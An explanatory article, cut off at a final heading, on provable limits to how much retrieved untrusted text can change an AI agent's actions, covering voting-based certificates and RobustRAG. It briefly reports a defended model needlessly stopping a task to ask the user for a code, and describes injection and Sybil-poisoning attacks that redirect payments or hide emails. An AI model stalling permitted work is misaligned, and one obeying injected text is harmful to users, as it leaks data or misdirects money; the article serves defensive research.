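# Provably limiting how much untrusted retrieved text can change an AI agent's actions

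## How retrieved text steers an agent, and what a proven limit would say

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, reads what they return, and chooses its next step. Much of that text comes from strangers. A web page, an email or a shared file can contain instructions aimed at the model, and an agent that follows them may leak private data, delete files or send money to the wrong person. Most defences train the model to resist such text, filter it out, or add warnings to the prompt, which makes known attacks succeed less often. A smaller body of research aims to prove mathematically that strangers' text can change the agent's behaviour only within a stated limit. The main methods are voting, in which the model reads each document separately and a program counts the answers, and techniques from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to keep published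 statistics from revealing any one person's data.

### The agent loop

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks and carries them out by calling tools. The system observes the results, updates its plan, and repeats this process until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on it far less often than it acts.

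An assistant might have tools to search the web, read the user's email and send money from the user's bank account. The user asks it to pay this week's invoice from the plumber, after checking the firm's bank details. The software around the model first assembles a context, one long text that holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the three tools, and the user's request. The model reads the context and generates a tool call to search the inbox for the word "invoice". The software runs the search and appends the matching emails to the context. The model reads the longer context and generates a web search for the plumbing firm. The software appends the ten pages that this search returns. The model then generates a call to the payment tool with two arguments, an account number and an amount of 240 euros. When the bank's confirmation arrives, the model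 tells the user in a short message that the payment was made.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. Before turn $j$, the model receives a context $c_j$, which contains the system prompt, the list of tools, the user's request $u$, and every action and tool result so far. The model then either calls a tool, which changes the state of the environment and returns an observation $o_j$, or writes a final answer. Observations are the only part of the context that comes from outside the boundary of trust. In the payment run, they are the emails, the ten web pages and the bank's confirmation. Strangers can write emails and web pages, but they can also put text in less obvious places, such as the reference line of an incoming payment on a bank statement.

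A conventional program separates instructions from data with types, call boundaries and access checks, but in an agent the separation often exists only as prose in the prompt. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) write the model's input as $z = \mathrm{concat}(I_T, O_U)$, a single sequence that joins trusted instructions to untrusted observations. Every word the model generates depends on this whole sequence. Delimiters around the untrusted part add a few symbols to $z$, but they don't force the model's attention to that part (the weight it gives that text when generating output) to zero.

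Developers train models to rank their sources by authority. *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), summarises the ranking in several vendors' documents. The model maker's hard rules come first, then the operator's prompt, then the user's message. Tool outputs, retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. Training makes models tend to follow this ranking, but nothing in the architecture enforces it.

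A rule to ignore every instruction in a tool result would keep the agent from doing its job, because some of those instructions are legitimate. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a website that asks the visitor to enter a code sent to their inbox. The plumber's invoice is another example, since the assistant has to act on its instruction to pay a certain sum to a certain account by Friday.

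### Prompt injection, and what the attacker controls

Prompt injection exploits this shared channel. Damianakis and Psounis describe the context as a triple $\langle s, u, d \rangle$ of system prompt, user message and data segments. The attacker puts a text $x$ in one of the data segments, written so that the model treats it as a high-authority instruction and acts against $s$ or against what the user meant by $u$. This is indirect injection, in which the attacker only leaves text for the agent to find. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection.

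Prompt injection happens outside laboratories. Damianakis and Psounis list a working exploit that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any click by the victim, and a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

In the payment example, an attacker might email the user a hidden instruction for the assistant to send 240 euros to a different account. The attacker could instead publish a web page that lists a false account number for the plumber. That page contains no injected command, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through. A limit on influence covers both attacks because it applies to any text in the attacker's documents, whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

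Every such limit depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker controls and knows. Control is usually measured in documents, where a document is one unit of retrieved text, such as a page or an email. The corruption budget, $k'$, is the largest number of documents the attacker is assumed to control. A corrupted document may contain anything, at any length. If the assistant retrieves ten pages and the proof assumes $k' = 1$, the proof applies if the attacker wrote one of the pages but not if the attacker wrote two. No theorem can establish that the budget is right. One page in ten may be a fair assumption for a search over established sites, but a budget is harder to justify for an inbox, since anyone can send the user twenty emails from twenty addresses for almost nothing.

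How much an attacker knows matters a great deal when testing defences, and test set-ups vary widely in this respect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can see all of the model's internals, attackers who can query it and see the probabilities of its outputs, and attackers who see only the text it generates. Dhouib and colleagues consider only static attacks, which the attacker picks without reference to the defended model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, let attackers control part of a single data source, in effect a budget of one document, but showed them the whole conversation up to that point and the exact tool call to aim for.

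If a proof covers every possible text in the corrupted documents, most of these distinctions don't matter. The proof holds even for an attacker with full access to the model, because any text that attacker finds is one the proof covers. But if the defence uses random numbers, the guarantee generally holds only if the attacker chooses the text before they are drawn.

### Why a measured success rate is not a guarantee

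Researchers usually evaluate a defence by attacking it and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Dziemian and colleagues measured this rate through a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

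The 0.5% rate is per attempt, and attackers can try again. Throughout the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If attempts succeeded independently at 0.5%, about 140 would give the attacker even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an "upper bound" on single-turn vulnerability because the set-up favoured the attacker by giving participants more information than most real attackers would have. A cleverer participant could still have exceeded it, so it is not a bound in the mathematical sense.

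Newer models do better on this test. Gray Swan was still rerunning the competition in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and in September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger automated attacker and tested it on 100 new scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 tries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, resistance fell to 87%, and to 66% with the full allowance of 320 tries.

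Those scenarios used harmless goals, such as an unrelated entry in a health log, and the researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround the model, so 66% does not describe the product Google ships. But the defender was the same in all three measurements, and changing only the attacker took the score from 100% to 66%.

Defences that surround or retrain a model have also failed against attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to get past twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

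More testing can't close the gap, because there are too many texts to test. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) allows around $10^{250}$ possible 50-token passages. Testing 272,000 attempts covers a negligible fraction of them, and the attacker needs only one passage that works. Alpay and Alpay conclude that a violation on their own benchmark shows that the agent is insecure, but finding no violations doesn't certify anything.

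A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every attack within the corruption budget. The proof relies on how the system combines documents, so it holds whatever the documents contain and doesn't require a search for bad texts.

### Three things a proof could establish

Let $q$ be the trusted input (the system prompt and the user's request), $D$ the retrieved documents as they would be without an attacker, and $D'$ any version of $D$ in which an attacker has rewritten up to $k'$ documents. Let $A(q, D)$ be the agent's next action, meaning the tool's name and all its arguments.

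**The action is unchanged.** The proof establishes that

$$A(q, D') = A(q, D) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ within the budget.}$$

Suppose nine of the ten web pages list the plumber's account as ending in 4417. With $k' = 1$, this certificate means that the assistant pays 240 euros to that account no matter which one of the ten pages an attacker rewrites, or what the attacker writes there. Voting can prove this when the winning option leads by too many votes for $k'$ documents to overturn.

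The assistant sees only the documents that arrived, not the clean set $D$. This doesn't matter, because changing the corrupt documents back would recover $D$. If at most $k'$ of the documents are corrupt, and changing up to $k'$ of them could not alter the action, then $D$ would have produced the same action.

This guarantee can't hold for every possible set of documents. Imagine replacing the ten pages one at a time until all ten list an account ending in 9020. If no single replacement changed the payment, the final payment would be the same as the first, and the pages would have no influence. An agent that learns anything from its documents must therefore have tipping points, where replacing one document changes its action, and no certificate exists near them. So researchers issue certificates case by case and report the share of cases that get one.

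Equality can also serve as a training target. Dhouib and colleagues train a defended model with the aim that, when the context contains an injection, the user's task and the attacker's task each succeed as often as they would for the undefended model on the clean context. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections, their method cut the success rate of static attacks on an open Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The remaining 1.0% shows that the model does not satisfy the equality it was trained towards.

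**The probability of any action rises by a bounded amount.** Language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same documents can lead to different actions on different runs. A proof can then limit how far the attacker shifts the odds. For every action $a$ and every $D'$ within the budget, the limit may be a sum or a multiple:

$$\Pr[A(q,D') = a] \le \Pr[A(q,D) = a] + \epsilon \quad \text{or} \quad \Pr[A(q,D') = a] \le c \cdot \Pr[A(q,D) = a].$$

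Alpay and Alpay's definition fixes a class of bad outputs and requires that the probability of producing one differ by at most $\epsilon$ between a hostile observation and a comparable benign one. Differential privacy instead limits one probability to a multiple of the other, usually plus a small slack.

The choice between a sum and a multiple matters most for rare disasters. If the assistant would pay the attacker's account once in a million runs on clean documents, a sum with $\epsilon = 0.05$ would let the attacker raise that to about one run in twenty, while a multiple of 10 would cap it at one in 100,000. For common actions, the sum gives the tighter limit. An action with a clean probability of 0.3 has a ceiling of 0.35 under the sum and 3 under the multiple, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

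Unlike the unchanged-action certificate, a bound of this sort can hold for every set of documents, because it allows small shifts to accumulate as the pages change one after another. However, the theorem supplies only $\epsilon$ or $c$, so someone has to measure or assume the clean probability, which was one in a million in the example. If the model would pay a wrong account once in fifty runs with no attacker, multiplying by 10 gives a bound of one in five.

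**Untrusted text has no effect.** Computer security calls this noninterference, meaning that a given input makes no difference to a given output. Formally, $A(q, D') = A(q, D)$ for all $D$ and $D'$, with no budget limiting how much they differ. If the agent is random, the equality is between probability distributions. The action is then a function of $q$ alone. For the assistant, this would mean that the account and the amount come from the user's message or from a list of payees the user saved earlier, and that no email or web page can affect a payment, even if strangers wrote all of them. Designs enforce this by controlling which information can reach the payment tool, and they need no theory of how the model processes text.

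Noninterference always concerns a particular output. The assistant's payments can be independent of the emails even though its written summary of the inbox must depend on them. But applying noninterference strictly to payments would rule out the user's request, because the amount appears only in the plumber's email. Alpay and Alpay therefore allow some leakage. Their definition compares only observations that agree on the information the policy lets through, so a policy might admit the amount field of an invoice and nothing else. The operator then permits whoever writes that field to influence the amount paid.

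The same difficulty affects the unchanged-action certificate wherever one document is the only source of a fact. If the budget covers the invoice email, a certified payment can't take its amount from that email, since a forged invoice for 2,400 euros would have to produce the same payment as the real one for 240. The certificate limits the influence of honest and corrupt documents alike, so the ten web pages can support one only because they repeat one another.

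### Wrong answers, wrong actions and unchanged mistakes

An agent produces both text for the user and tool calls, and a guarantee about the text does not extend to the calls. If a planted page leads the assistant to report the wrong opening hours for the plumber, the user can check the answer, but if the page leads it to pay the wrong account, the money has gone. Syed and colleagues similarly say that someone can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while the same error by an agent in a financial account may be hard to reverse.

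An attack can also change an agent's actions within a single run without visibly changing its final message. In most scenarios of the Gray Swan competition, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then wrote a final message that showed no sign of it. A proof that the final message is unchanged would not protect against such an attack, since the message may look just as it would have without one.

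A proof about actions has to cover the arguments as well as the tool. Proving that the assistant will call the payment tool is of little use if retrieved text can change the account number. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the agent called the target tool with essentially every argument as the attacker specified. That is a reasonable way to score attacks, but a call with the user's amount and a garbled account number would count as resistance, even though it would violate an unchanged-action certificate.

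An unchanged action can still be wrong. Suppose the model misreads a decimal point and would pay 2,400 euros with no attacker present. A certificate can hold for that payment, which means that no attacker within the budget can prevent the mistake. An assistant that refuses every request is also unchanged under any attack. Dhouib and colleagues observed a milder version of this in models trained against injection. When told to complete a password change from start to finish, a defended model stopped halfway and asked the user for a verification code that it could have looked up itself. For question answering, where an answer key exists, researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test questions for which the system's answer is correct and provably stays correct under every attack within the budget.

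## Voting over documents read separately

If the model reads each document alone, a simple vote count can prove that an attacker's documents don't change a decision. In the plumber's bill example, the invoice email gives an account ending in 9020, the user's address book has one ending in 4417, and the assistant has retrieved ten web pages about the firm. The software calls the model separately for each page, giving it the user's question, the two account numbers and that page. The model answers with one of the two numbers or "no information". An ordinary program then counts the answers and picks the number with the most votes.

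Each call contains at most one page, so an attacker who controls $k'$ pages can change at most $k'$ votes, whatever the pages contain and however the model processes text. The argument requires that the same page always produce the same vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) ensures this in its RobustRAG system by having the model always choose the most likely next word. The software must also fix the list of options before the calls begin, because a page that could add an option would affect every call.

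The proof covers the ten pages and nothing else. Whoever wrote the email put an option on the list, but has no vote.

### How large a lead is enough

Suppose the attacker rewrites $k'$ of the pages that the search returned. Let $n_1$ be the winner's votes before the attack and $n_2$ the runner-up's. At worst, all $k'$ pages had backed the winner and now back the runner-up. The winner keeps at least $n_1 - k'$ votes and the runner-up reaches at most $n_2 + k'$, so the result stands if

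$$n_1 - k' > n_2 + k', \quad \text{that is,} \quad n_1 - n_2 > 2k'.$$

Many attackers can't edit other people's pages and can only publish new ones. If $k'$ planted pages enter the top $k$ search results, they push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest pages, and the other $k - k'$ survive. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the votes for the winner and runner-up among the survivors. The attacker can add $k'$ votes to the runner-up but can't take any from the winner, so the condition is

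$$h_1 - h_2 > k'.$$

Injection looks half as dangerous as rewriting here because the count already excludes the displaced pages. If all of those pages had voted for the winner, then $h_1 = n_1 - k'$ and $h_2 = n_2$, and the condition becomes $n_1 - n_2 > 2k'$ again. Injection is weaker only because the search ranking, not the attacker, determines which honest votes disappear.

Now suppose eight of the ten pages vote for 4417 and two out-of-date pages vote for 9020. An attacker who rewrites two pages can bring the vote to 6–4, and 4417 still wins. Rewriting three can tie the vote at 5–5, so the certificate covers two rewritten pages.

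For injection, the answer depends on where the two dissenting pages rank. If both rank near the top, three planted pages displace three votes for 4417. The remaining pages split 5–2, so the planted votes can again force a tie, at 5–5. If the dissenting pages rank ninth and tenth, four planted pages displace both of them and two votes for 4417, leaving a 6–0 vote that the four planted votes can't overturn.

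Xiang and colleagues compute the injection certificate from clean search results to evaluate the system. A running assistant has only the votes from the pages it retrieved, some of which may be planted. To recover the clean vote, it would have to remove $k'$ planted pages and restore the $k'$ pages they displaced, whose votes it never counted. Even against injection, the lead at run time must therefore exceed $2k'$ to show that the clean pages would have produced the same choice.

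Xiang and colleagues tested the vote on 100 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with ten Google results per question and one injected page. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 81% correctly with no attack, and 71% were certified correct. The corresponding figures for Llama-2-7B were 78% and 69%, and it answered 79% correctly when it read all ten pages together without a defence. On questions of this kind, voting barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

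### Several documents per vote

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that such voting requires the search to return enough good documents that each answer the question on their own, and that it multiplies the number of model calls. The document requirement is harder to avoid, but the extra calls may matter less than Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest, because each one is short. Xiang and colleagues measured a 1.63-times slowdown on the multiple-choice questions.

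A call is more likely to be able to answer if it reads several documents. The simplest way to do this is to divide the documents into groups that don't overlap and give each group one vote. A corrupt document still affects only one vote, but there are fewer votes. Twenty documents read one at a time can produce a lead of up to 20 votes, in which case the result stays the same even if an attacker rewrites nine of them. If they are read in pairs, the lead is at most 10, which is enough to withstand four rewritten documents.

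If pages are grouped by search rank, injecting one page can change several groups. Suppose the software pairs six pages as (1,2), (3,4) and (5,6). A page planted at the top shifts the rest down, so the pairs become (planted,1), (2,3) and (4,5). All three pairs have changed, though only one contains the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues handle this by checking every position where planted pages could land and keeping the worst result.

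A system can also vote over subsets that overlap. Twenty documents contain $\binom{20}{3} = 1140$ subsets of three. If one document is corrupt, $\binom{19}{3} = 969$ subsets avoid it, so it touches the other 171, or 15%. If two are corrupt, $\binom{18}{3} = 816$ subsets avoid both, and 324 subsets, or 28.4%, contain at least one. The share is slightly less than double because 18 subsets contain both. For $k$ documents and subsets of size $s$, the share touched is

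$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{k-k'}{s} \Big/ \binom{k}{s}.$$

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a bound with this formula for pixels in an image, and the same counting works for documents. At worst, every touched subset switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then loses a share $\Delta$ of the votes and the runner-up gains it, so the winner is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its lead exceeds $2\Delta$.

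| Corrupt documents among 20 | Subsets of three touched | Lead the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 (15%) | above 30 points |
| 2 | 324 (28.4%) | above 56.8 points |
| 3 | 460 (40.4%) | above 80.7 points |
| 4 | 580 (50.9%) | no lead is enough |

Groups that don't overlap give nearly the same thresholds as overlapping subsets. Twenty documents make seven groups of up to three, so the lead must exceed two sevenths of the votes (28.6 percentage points) against one corrupt document and four sevenths (57.1 points) against two. Overlapping subsets give a much finer count, with 1,140 votes instead of seven, but they help little when the answer depends on combining two documents, since only 18 subsets contain both.

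Voting over subsets can also withstand fewer rewritten documents than voting over single documents when one good document is enough to answer the question. Suppose ten of the twenty documents give the right account and ten are irrelevant. Reading each document separately gives a 10–0 vote, so the right answer still wins if any four documents are rewritten. With subsets of three, 89.5% of the subsets contain at least one useful document. Even if the model finds the answer in every one of those, the right answer is guaranteed to win against only three rewritten documents.

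*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent defence that uses subsets of the retrieved texts. It requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, which is equivalent to $2\Delta < 1$. In the default setting of eight texts and subsets of three, 35 of the 56 subsets stay clean if one text is poisoned, but only 20 if two are. The system combines embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts' meaning, instead of counting answers. The theorem limits how far the combined embedding can move, but the model's answer could still change within that limit.

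### When the system samples only some subsets

Voting over all 1,140 subsets would take 1,140 model calls for one question. A system can make fewer calls by drawing some subsets at random and estimating the vote shares, but a random sample can exaggerate the winner's lead. The certificate must therefore use a cautious lower limit on the winner's true share, which the Clopper–Pearson method computes from the winner's vote count and the sample size.

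Suppose 80 of 100 sampled subsets vote for 4417 and 20 for 9020. At 95% confidence, the lower limit on the true share for 4417 is about 72%. Certifying the result against one corrupt document requires a lead above 30 points, which means a share above 65% when there are only two answers, so this sample is sufficient. Two corrupt documents require a share above 78.4%, so the sample is insufficient even though the observed share is 80%. A sample of 1,000 with the same split would raise the lower limit to only about 77.8%. If a full count of all 1,140 subsets came out at 80%, it would certify the result against two corrupt documents without a confidence interval.

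With more than two options, the limits have to hold for every option at once, which makes each one looser. A sampled certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, 5% in this example. The certificate covers the vote over all subsets, but a running system decides from a fresh sample, which could have a different winner. Levine and Feizi's classifier abstains when the vote in the sample is too close to identify the winner reliably.

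### Ancestors in image recognition and poisoned training data

These proofs come from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label wins. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the guarantee for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top two labels have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change to the image smaller than

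$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The method typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 samples per image. Delattre and Cao point out that prompts lack a clear notion of a small change. Counting whole documents supplies one, because a change can be small in the number of documents it affects, however much it alters each of them.

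Levine and Feizi's 2019 paper uses randomised ablation, which deletes most of the image instead of adding noise. On pictures of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels at random for each vote, and certified more than half of the test images against any change to eight pixels. The vote over random subsets of documents uses the same method, with documents in place of pixels.

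Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) applied voting to poisoned training data, where an attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, they trained many models on random subsamples and let them vote. Their theorem gives a separate limit for each kind of tampering. With 20 items, subsamples of three and a lead of 60 points, it allows two modifications, three insertions or five deletions. The researchers also proved that nobody can certify a larger number without assumptions about how the models learn.

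The closest precursor to document voting is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which divides the training data into partitions that don't overlap, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. Adding or removing a training example affects only one partition, so it changes at most one vote and reduces the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most two. The certificate therefore covers a total number of additions and removals up to half the lead, with a small adjustment for ties. It needs no confidence interval because the method involves no sampling.

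A hash function assigns each example to a partition using a number computed from the example's own content. Inserting one example therefore can't move the others to different partitions, whereas inserting a web page can move other pages when software groups them by rank. An altered example may land in a different partition and change two votes, so Levine and Feizi count an alteration as one removal plus one insertion. They certified at least half of the handwritten digits against more than 500 insertions or removals, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

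Later variants assign each example to several voters in a fixed pattern. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each partition in several models, and *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses hashes to make the subsamples reproducible and limit how many can include the same example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproved conjecture, that partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, which may leave little room for improvement.

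The proof applies to a vote with a single winner, and it can fail when a system needs a list. Pathmanathan and colleagues adapted partition voting to the search step by cutting documents into fragments, running many searches over combinations of fragments, and keeping the $p$ documents that appeared most often. A poisoned document can enter that list without ranking first in most searches. Keeping only one document restores the guarantee but makes the system much less useful.

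### What the count assumes

Defences that rely on agreement need honest documents to outnumber corrupt ones. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *RAGSentinel* as $k' < k/2$, where $k'$ of the $k$ retrieved documents are corrupt. For voting, this is necessary but far from sufficient, because honest documents may be irrelevant or disagree with one another. Xiang and colleagues therefore distinguish useful honest documents from noisy ones and require the useful ones to outnumber the corrupt ones. If seven of the ten pages about the plumber list no account number, the other three vote 3–0 at best. That result survives any one rewritten page, but two could overturn it, even though eight of the ten pages would still be honest.

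The sources also need to be independent. If ten business directories all copy their entries from one database, their vote will be unanimous, but an attacker who changes the database changes all ten pages. The theorem still holds, but it was wrong to assume a budget of one corrupted page.

The program counting the votes must recognise when two votes are the same. This is easy with account numbers, but for an open question one call may return "Mount Everest" and another "Everest is the highest", which a program that compares text exactly would count as different answers. Combining free text requires other methods, with their own proofs. A method for voting on tool calls must also handle arguments, such as the wording of an email, that have no short list of possible values.

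### One author posing as many sources

Voting counts each document separately, but one attacker can write many documents, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *The RAG Paradox (2025)* describes an attacker who sees which outside sites a system cites and automatically uploads large numbers of false documents to them.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, had a language model write six differently worded passages supporting the same false answer, enough to fill most of the top ten search results. A filter for shared words caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter that compared meanings caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of legitimate pairs of passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 98.6% but flagged 12.1% of the legitimate pairs. Legitimate passages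 that agree also resemble one another, so removing similar passages removes some of the agreement that a vote needs.

In one test, Lee and Kim placed the six false passages alongside two that supported the right answer and two fillers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that read all ten together gave the attacker's answer to 22.8% of questions and the right answer to 19.2%. It gave another answer or none to the rest. If the model had read the passages separately and followed each one, the vote would have been 6–2 for the attacker every time. A system that assumed one corrupt document would have certified the false answer, because its lead of four votes exceeds the required two.

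An attacker can get a majority of the search results without controlling much of the web or a database. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, added three false passages to each question's pool of 50 candidates, from which a search model picked the top five. All three reached the top five in 52.9% of cases. The set-up favoured the attacker somewhat, because the passages skipped an earlier filtering step.

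Li and colleagues then tested RobustRAG and another defence that relies on agreement, using short free-text answers. The attack succeeded in about 23% of cases when one false passage reached the top five, 52% with two and 59% with three. They note that these results don't contradict the published guarantees, which apply only under their stated conditions.

An attacker who controls a majority of the retrieved pages can win the vote, and fewer pages are enough when the honest ones disagree. Xiang and colleagues defend a small corruption budget for web search by arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites, but the attacker doesn't need all of them. A system could group all pages from one website so that each site gets one vote, however many pages it publishes. The corruption budget would then count websites instead of pages, but an attacker can register more than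 one website.

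## Combining free-text answers: RobustRAG

Suppose the user asks the assistant where the plumber's workshop is, a question with no fixed list of answers. A simple vote would count "Mill Lane" and "14 Mill Lane" as different answers. If seven honest pages each word the address differently, an attacker with two pages can put the same false address on both and win by two votes to one.

RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, has two methods of combining free-text answers. Keyword aggregation counts the words that the answers have in common. Decoding aggregation adds up the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. Neither method uses a language model to group answers that mean the same thing, because the attacker's text would then reach that model and the proof would no longer hold.

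### Counting keywords

Keyword aggregation has five steps.

1. The software gives the model the question and one page, and tells it to write "I don't know" if the page has no relevant information. It does this separately for every page.
2. It discards the "I don't know" answers. Let $n$ be the number that remain.
3. A conventional language-processing program extracts keywords from each answer. It keeps nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, along with phrases made of neighbouring keywords, and drops words such as "the" and "is". Each keyword counts once per answer.
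4. The software keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold, $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$.
5. It sorts these keywords alphabetically and asks the model the original question again, this time with the keywords and no pages.

Each keyword counts once per answer, so a page that repeats a false address a hundred times can't raise its count by more than one. An attacker with $k'$ pages can raise any keyword's count by at most $k'$. Sorting the keywords prevents the attacker from influencing their order, so the final prompt depends only on which keywords are kept.

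The threshold is a fraction $\alpha$ of the pages that gave an answer, capped at $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$, a keyword needs to appear in three answers out of ten, or two out of five. The threshold falls when few pages answer so that the software doesn't throw away every keyword, but this weakens the defence. If only three pages answer, the threshold is 0.9, so a keyword found only in the answer from one planted page passes. The number of pages that answer therefore matters as much as the number retrieved. Li and colleagues gave RobustRAG only five passages per question, which may help explain why one false passage succeeded in about 23% of their tests.

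### Which keywords an attacker can control

To certify an answer, a separate program starts from clean search results and works out every reply an attacker could cause. As in the vote, $k'$ planted pages push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest pages and leave the others unchanged. The program runs the model on each remaining honest page and counts the keywords in the $n$ resulting answers.

The planted pages may produce answers or "I don't know". Let $e$ be the number that produce answers, from 0 to $k'$. The threshold is then $\mu_e = \min(\alpha(n+e), \beta)$. What happens to a keyword depends on its count $c$ in the honest answers:

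- If $c \ge \mu_e$, the keyword always survives, because planted pages can add to a count but can't subtract from it.
- If $c < \mu_e - e$, it never survives, even if every planted page repeats it.
- If $\mu_e - e \le c < \mu_e$, the attacker decides whether it survives.

A word that no honest answer contains has a count of zero, so the attacker can't introduce it as long as $\mu_e > e$. For every value of $e$, the program takes each subset of the keywords that the attacker controls, adds the keywords that always survive, and asks the model the question with the resulting list. The replies form a finite set that contains everything the attacker could make the system write. The program scores each reply against a reference answer and records the lowest score.

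Suppose the assistant retrieves ten pages about the workshop, the budget is one planted page, and $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$. Of the nine surviving honest pages, seven yield an answer. "Mill Lane" appears in six answers, "old bakery" in two and "bridge" in two. "Harbour Road", the firm's former address, appears in one. (The real program would also count "Mill" and "Lane" separately.)

If the planted page also yields an answer, the threshold is $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$. "Mill Lane" always survives. The attacker can raise the count for "Harbour Road" only to two and the count for a new address only to one, so neither survives. But "old bakery" and "bridge" would each reach three if the planted page repeated them, so the program must test four lists: "Mill Lane" alone, with "old bakery", with "bridge", and with both. If the planted page yields no answer, the threshold is 2.1 and only "Mill Lane"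 survives, which is already one of the four lists. If the model's reply contains "Mill Lane" in all four cases, no single planted page can prevent a correct answer.

The attacker's best opportunity here would be to repeat a mistake already present in legitimate pages. If two pages had given the old address, a planted page that repeated it could bring "Harbour Road" into the final prompt next to "Mill Lane". The certificate would then depend on the model choosing "Mill Lane" every time it saw both.

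This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, that the action stays unchanged. The attacker can still switch the reply to another in the finite set, and the proof shows only that every reply in the set is good enough. For questions with short answers, Xiang and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer. "Mill Lane, formerly Harbour Road" would count as correct, and so would a reply that offered both addresses without choosing between them.

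The number of lists doubles with each keyword the attacker controls. Fifteen such keywords give 32,768 lists, and if there are more than fifteen, the researchers stop and treat the question as uncertified. Longer texts contain many more keywords, so for biographies the researchers have the model write short phrases instead of prose, and they keep only those of more than two words.

### Adding up next-token probabilities

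A list of keywords doesn't record how the words relate to one another, which matters when the answer is a paragraph. Decoding aggregation instead combines the pages while the model writes the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software first drops any page for which the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 or more. It then runs a separate copy of the prompt for each remaining page, and every copy continues from the same partial answer.

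At each step, the software sums each token's probabilities across the remaining pages. Let $A$ be the highest sum and $B$ the second highest. If $A - B$ is greater than a chosen threshold $\eta$, the software adds the token with the highest sum to the answer. Otherwise it adds the no-retrieval token, which is the token the model would choose from the question and the partial answer alone.

The fallback works because much of a sentence follows from grammar. After "The workshop is located", a model can continue with "on" or "in" without a web page, but it needs one to name the street. In short answers, almost every token carries information, so Xiang and colleagues set $\eta = 0$, which limits the fallback to ties. For biographies, they use $\eta = 1$ to favour quality or $\eta = 4$ to favour robustness.

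### A tree of possible replies

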